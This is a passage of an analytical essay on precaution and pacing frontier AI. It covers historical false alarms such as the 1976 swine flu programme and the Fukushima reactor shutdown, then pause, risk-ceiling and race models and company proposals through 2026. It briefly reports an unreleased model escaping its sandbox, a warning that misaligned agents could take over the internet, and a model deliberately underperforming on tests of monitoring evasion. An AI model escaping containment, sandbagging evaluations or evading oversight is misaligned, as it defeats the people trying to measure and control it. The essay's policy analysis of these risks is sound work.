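Two of the four false alarms show how precaution can do harm. In January 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The virus resembled the one that caused the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed at least 40 million people. Experts believed that every previous new strain had been followed by a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

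The swine flu epidemic that US officials feared in 1976 never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million in compensation.

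One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would take too long. In the 1957 epidemic, health workers had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the big outbreaks began. With hindsight, storing the vaccine would have kept the option open without the side effects. The AI workers' request of July 2026 is similar and faces the same objection, that a stored tool is useful only if people can bring it out in time.

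The other case is the delay of food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill insects and germs in food. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963, but withdrew its permission for bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no new uses until the 1980s. By then, the World Health Organization had reviewed the studies and found food irradiated at moderate doses safe to eat.

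The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs, and that treating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner accept that the FDA was wrong about the danger to consumers, but dispute how much harm the delay did. They say that better hygiene could have prevented much of the same illness, and point out that many people blame shoppers, not regulators, for how little irradiated food is on sale. Any estimate of lost benefits depends on the assumption that people would have bought the product, and many didn't want it even after the FDA allowed it. Some opponents still doubt that irradiated food is safe. Researchers had tried to build in a safety margin by feeding animals very heavily irradiated food, but the animals refused to eat it.

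### Japan after Fukushima

The best measurement of harm from a precaution comes from Japan. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Within 14 months, every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions of Japan where electricity prices had risen by different amounts. Prices rose by 33 percent in Hokkaido, which had got 44 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, and by 15 percent in Chugoku, which had got 3 percent from nuclear. They checked whether cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive, as it would if people heated their homes less. They estimate that higher prices caused at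 least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 largest cities, which have 28 percent of Japan's population.

For comparison, they cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. They conclude that stopping the reactors has contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the retitled version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), omits this comparison.

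The shutdown could only prevent another accident, so that comparison was the wrong way to judge it. But a better comparison also counts against the shutdown. Suppose that running the reactors for those four years had carried a 5 percent chance of a second accident. That accident would have had to kill more than 25,000 people for the shutdown to save lives on balance, even if higher prices killed nobody outside the 21 cities. Defending the shutdown therefore requires believing that a much deadlier accident was possible, or giving a lot of weight to other losses, such as abandoned towns.

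The evacuation was a precaution too, and it accounts for most of the deaths attributed to the accident, though radiation might have killed more people if everyone had stayed. The evacuation did harm through the strain of moving, and the other precaution through cold homes. Officials could have reduced the harm from cold homes by helping people with their heating bills. So the study is strong evidence that a sweeping precaution can cause deaths that go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that such deaths are unavoidable.

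### How far the cases apply to AI

People arguing for or against precaution chose most of these examples. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, blames opposition to the precautionary principle on "vested interests" and on scientists who wait for too much evidence. Many of the 88 alleged false alarms came from authors campaigning against regulation. The record also has an unintended bias, because a harm that a precaution prevents leaves no victims to count. The people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976 were easy to find, but if swine flu had returned and the vaccine had stopped it, nobody could have named the people it saved.

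In all these cases, people were still there afterwards to find the mistake and correct it. After 1976 the United States set up a national system for tracking disease, and it dropped the warning label on saccharin once scientists understood that its effect on rats did not carry over to people. If a loss of control over AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. The technologies in these cases also did not speed up their own development. The record is therefore a fair guide to the losses restraint can cause and how people behave under it, but a poor guide to how likely the feared disaster is.

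The gene-splicing moratorium is the most encouraging case of how researchers behaved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as evidence that scientists may agree to limits on their own research. Berg doubted that the same approach would work in disputes that involved money and entrenched opponents on both sides. He thought the moratorium had worked because the researchers raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before an opposition could form.

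AI in 2026 has the first of those advantages, since many of the people who build it have warned about its risks. There are also few developers at the frontier. But no single funder can enforce a pause the way the NIH could enforce its rules. AI companies are also already selling their products and competing with rivals abroad, whereas the biotechnology industry grew mostly after the rules had loosened.

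The biologists' pause was also easier to keep. It covered only two kinds of experiment, so laboratories could carry on with other work, and a committee could finish the task of holding a conference and agreeing on safety rules. An AI pause could have a similar end date if it were for writing rules and training inspectors, but not if it had to last until researchers solved alignment.

The gradual loosening of the rules is the hardest feature to copy. Biologists could relax the rules because K-12 stayed the same organism from 1974 to 1981, so each year's results added to what they knew about it. AI developers keep replacing the system they are studying with a more capable one, so old results may not apply. If capability advances faster than testing, the evidence for loosening the rules will be out of date before anyone can use it.

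## Bans, pauses, speed limits and risk ceilings

Anyone who writes rules for frontier AI has to choose what to hold fixed while the technology changes, which could be a date, a level of capability, a way of using computing power or an amount of risk. Their rules then leave the others uncontrolled.

### What each restraint fixes

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, which would hold AI capability near its present level. Their ban would have no end date, so nobody can say how much benefit people would give up. The signatories of the October 2025 statement also want a ban, but would lift it once scientists and the public were satisfied.

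A timed pause lasts for a set period, after which developers resume even if nobody has learned anything. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. No leading company paused.

An if-then commitment ties safeguards to capability. A company might promise, for example, that if a model can give real help with making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until users can't easily get round its refusals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains commitments of this kind. They cause no delay while safeguards keep up with capability, but if safeguards fall behind, the length of the delay is unknown. How well the commitments work depends heavily on who decides whether a model has reached the specified capability.

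A waiting period slows recursive self-improvement by barring a model much more capable than earlier ones from helping to build its successors until some time has passed. Lifland quotes Amodei's suggestion of an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. A waiting period limits the feedback loop, whereas the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo analysed caps the scale of the technology.

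Under a capability limit, companies agree not to go beyond a certain level until they can show that their safeguards are good enough. A risk ceiling caps the hazard rate. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. If three companies stayed exactly at that ceiling for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would still be 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 percent.

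| Restraint | What it fixes | What it leaves to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite ban | Capability, near today's level | How long people go without later benefits |
| Timed pause | The length of the delay | How much safer development is afterwards |
| If-then commitment | The safeguards for each level of capability | How long the safeguards take |
| Waiting period | The time before a new model can do AI research | How dangerous the next model is |
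| Minimum shares of computing power | How much goes to customers and to safety research | How much safety the research produces |
| Capability limit | The highest capability for now | When the limit can rise |
| Risk ceiling | The hazard rate | How much delay it takes to stay below it |

The last column matters because nobody knows how well safety research will go. Disappointing research leads to more danger under a rule that fixes how a company uses its computing power, but to more delay under a risk ceiling.

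### Two promises and one unknown

Governments would like to promise a limit on danger to people who fear a catastrophe and a limit on delay to people who fear losing to a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan works out when a government can keep both promises.

The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company divides its computing power among three uses. At full speed, 45 percent serves customers, 50 percent goes to research that raises capability, and 5 percent goes to safety research. The company's total computing power doubles every six months. The hazard rate at any moment is

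*λ* = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*).

State risk, *h*, is the monthly danger of having a model as capable as the current one, and step risk, *k*, is the danger of each unit of capability gained. Capability rises at speed *v*, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of this model and of every later one. A pause reduces *v* to zero, which removes the step risk but leaves the state risk.

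How much a month of safety research adds to *S* is unknown. Gan starts from an assumed value and asks how far below it the true value could be before the government has to break one of its promises.

At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. The risk ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent a month in total. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times the total ceiling, so researchers have to halve that risk almost six times. This takes 17.2 months if all the computing power goes to safety research.

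The government allows a 12-month delay, which gives the researchers at most 30 months. They can finish in time if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, no rule can satisfy both promises, because nobody can produce the knowledge before the deadline.

Gan then constructs a rule that comes close to this minimum. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. After that it follows the full-speed path one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so research that would have taken half of it a year earlier now takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety. Under this rule the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over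 five years.

The measure is more drastic than a 13 percent loss suggests, since customers would get no AI services for 30 months. The loss is small only because Gan's assumptions imply that a month of services is worth about 100 times as much at the end of the five years as at the start, so the early years add little to the total. It is hard to imagine a government shutting down every AI service for that long. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the rule, but it is unclear who would pay for that growth when there are no customers.

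Better evidence would reduce how much customers lose under the guarantee. If the government knew that safety research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of safety work at the start could be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

### Judgements all the way down

These inputs all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurement. The 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies and the year of acceptable delay are taken directly from it, and the productivity of safety research is derived from it. The group judged that having outside assessors limit each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that a month of safety research at the usual level must then remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The guarantee fails if the group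 overestimated how much the outside assessors would reduce the risk.

Others think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the required productivity stayed the same, but this was because Gan lowered the risk ceiling in proportion to the danger.

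Suppose instead that the law keeps the original ceiling and the full-speed risk is really 5 percent. All the hazards are then about 27 times smaller. Even in the last month at full speed, the hazard rate is about 4.4 percent a month, below the ceiling of 4.9 percent, so the law never slows anyone down. If two assessors disagree about the danger, one could conclude that the ceiling requires a long pause and the other that it requires no slowdown.

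A ceiling therefore works only as well as the assessors estimate the risk. Inspectors can count chips and check what a company uses them for, but nobody can measure the hazard rate directly. The AI Futures Project proposed the 1 percent example but now has doubts. In a recent post that Lifland links to, it argues that basing the pace on safety cases (a company's structured arguments that its system is safe enough) is the wrong approach for now. It prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

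### Chips that pile up during a pause

Gan's rule uses the growth in computing power during a pause, which usually counts against pausing. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start of the scenario, then goes back to putting half its computing power into capability research. It now has four times as much computing power. In Gan's model, that makes research twice as fast at any given level of capability, and the supply of computing power keeps growing.

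On these assumptions, after a 12-month pause the company needs only about 11 months to make the progress that would have taken 18, so it reaches the end of the scenario about five months late. After a two-year pause, the same progress takes six and a half months, and the company finishes about 12 and a half months late.

So a pause early in the scenario gives researchers more time with weak models and less with strong ones. That is a bad trade if Amodei is right that researchers learn far more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. The pause also leaves governments less time to react while capabilities are rising.

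Gan's rule avoids this because it limits the company to an eighth of its computing power when development resumes. An agreement could also limit the supply of chips. A pause that simply ends, as the one in the 2023 letter might have, limits neither computing power nor the supply of chips.

The size of the problem depends on whether investors keep buying chips. If a pause drove them away, as wolajacy expects, little computing power would build up. A critic can worry that a pause would end in a sudden leap or that it would cause a long stagnation, but each outcome makes the other less likely.

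### What companies had done by December 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, this would require a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds for what counts as moving too fast, and a body with the standing to call a pause. None of these existed at the time.

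OpenAI paused without waiting for the others. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later wrote that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost".

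In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, as banks do with some of their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said this was urgent because a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

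Anthropic committed to working with the outside evaluators and has begun doing so. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The accord is voluntary, so companies can decline to follow the recommendations. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

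Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

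Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes two delays Anthropic has already adopted. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) adds that the start moved from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

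Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates from his modelling that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The waiting period could do more, if companies kept to it throughout.

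| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In Gan's scenario, a comparable rule has much less effect, since researchers would have to use models 21 months out of date to delay progress by a year. The two models differ even on whether a wait delays progress by more or less than its own length. The figures are best read as a sign that a 14-day wait is a small step, which Anthropic doesn't deny.

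### A speed limit that measures the wrong thing?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

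OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, the score Pachocki had published the week before, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't yet restrain anyone because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

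Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own record. He accepts that the score helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these drawbacks with his figures.

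The most familiar problem with limiting perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is that it leaves out later training, when developers reward models for solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but Anthropic rates their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but has a lower rating, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

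Companies could also cheat easily by changing the training so that the score gets worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them to do more of the later training, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for that later stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

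Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to take, and a model that can evade monitoring might deliberately do badly on a test of that ability. A combination of measures is harder to game than any one of them, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

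### Too little, too much

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan falls far short. The United States leads China by months, so a slowdown in one country can't last the many years that Lifland considers necessary. The group wants an early pause at home, followed by a determined effort to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed intent on racing, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

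Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind Amodei's plan, which is for Anthropic to set an example that competitors copy. That strategy works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and Mowshowitz argues that it pushes the others to race towards superintelligence as well. He considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks getting everyone to adopt it does not justify a faster race. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to be stricter and companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

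Häggström's demand for the consent of most of humanity is more radical still. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but under its proposal the companies would agree on the limits. No measure that companies had adopted by December 2026 gave the public a vote.

The main objections to restraint are that it delays benefits and gives up a lead. Amodei raises both when he argues against a pause. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first.

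The objection that delay postpones benefits is weak against a delay of a few weeks but strong against an indefinite ban. People die when a cure arrives a month late, but by Bostrom's calculations, even people who count only those now alive should often accept a wait of months or years if researchers use the time well. The strength of the objection that delay gives up a lead depends less on the length of the delay than on how a rival responds.

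### Racing against a rival

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team whose skill level minus safety level is highest wins, because taking care slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

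A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the losers, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. The follower prefers this to losing if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. So if the leader chooses more safety than *d*/*e*, the follower will overtake it.

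| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

A leader can thus be more careful when its lead is larger or its rival is less hostile. This supports the case for protecting the American lead and equally the case for better relations with China, because halving the hostility does as much good as doubling the lead.

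More teams make the race more dangerous. Skill here is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If *e* is 1 and no team knows any team's skill, even its own, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's skill. With two teams, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because close rivals realise how close they are.

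That result complicates the case for inspections, since inspectors who confirm that a rival has paused may also reveal how far behind it is. But the teams in this model choose only once and can't make agreements. If they could make agreements, inspectors might catch a violation in time for the other side to respond.

### How long an agreement could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to copy as the gap closes. The six-month and 12-month figures both come from the AI Futures Project. To reconcile them, Gan has to assume that about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying.

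A country that restrains only its own companies can make the world less safe. In this scenario, a risk ceiling or a waiting period for new research models lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance worldwide. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up by building a very capable system with less care. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly.

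If the leader and the follower both pause for a year while safety research continues, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 27 percent. If only the leader pauses, it falls to 29 percent, so the follower's cooperation makes little difference in the first year. It matters after that, because a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would fall behind. A joint pause of two years lowers the chance to 7 percent.

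That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defending against its systems. If both countries instead continue until they finish, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 79 percent. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so the follower's later rise in capability remains very dangerous.

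An agreement also has to survive the temptation to cheat. Gan gives each country these invented payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up with a payoff of 1.0. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other side restarts and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting away with it falls to 1.5/2.2, or about 68 percent.

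Inspectors therefore need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat before it catches up with the other side's frozen frontier. But the time they have to do this shrinks, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it.

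With Gan's figures, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.9 months. If inspectors also verify that both countries do equal safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much cheaper or faster monitoring than in Gan's figures.

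A follower country with as much computing power as the leader could catch up even sooner, in 4.4 months. In that case, at Gan's basic payoffs, the agreement would never begin.

Passing Gan's test, which concerns incentives, doesn't make an agreement safe. Even with as much monitoring as both countries would pay for at the start, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about half the time. Racing also remains a stable outcome even when an agreement is possible, so both countries may race because each expects the other to.

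The dates shouldn't be taken literally. Gan says there is no evidence for setting the values of survival and control that the payoffs depend on. Monitoring costs include only resources, but governments may worry more about inspectors learning their secrets. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the frozen frontier. In the same scenario, a leader that restarts after three years still reaches the final level first. If only finishing first matters, a follower has much less reason to cheat.

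The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. More computing power makes a secret advance faster, so an agreement that freezes models but lets both sides keep adding chips becomes harder to enforce each month. Limiting new chips would slow this trend and reduce the jump in capability when the pause ends.

### How the proposals look from China

An agreement also requires the other side to take the offer seriously. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic made its June proposal days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

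Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that some American sceptics also think such warnings look like a business strategy for a company that is still racing. Mark Riedl, a researcher at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train".

凤凰网 covered the December exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic more neutrally, comparing the proposed limit to a speed-limit sign and explaining Kaplan's technical objections. A university commentary and a news report are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept, but they suggest that Chinese readers know the proposals in some detail and are aware of the commercial interests of the companies making them.

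One reason Lifland gives for an early American pause is that it would show China that the United States is serious. A pause that cost AI companies revenue would be harder to dismiss as marketing than a 14-day wait.
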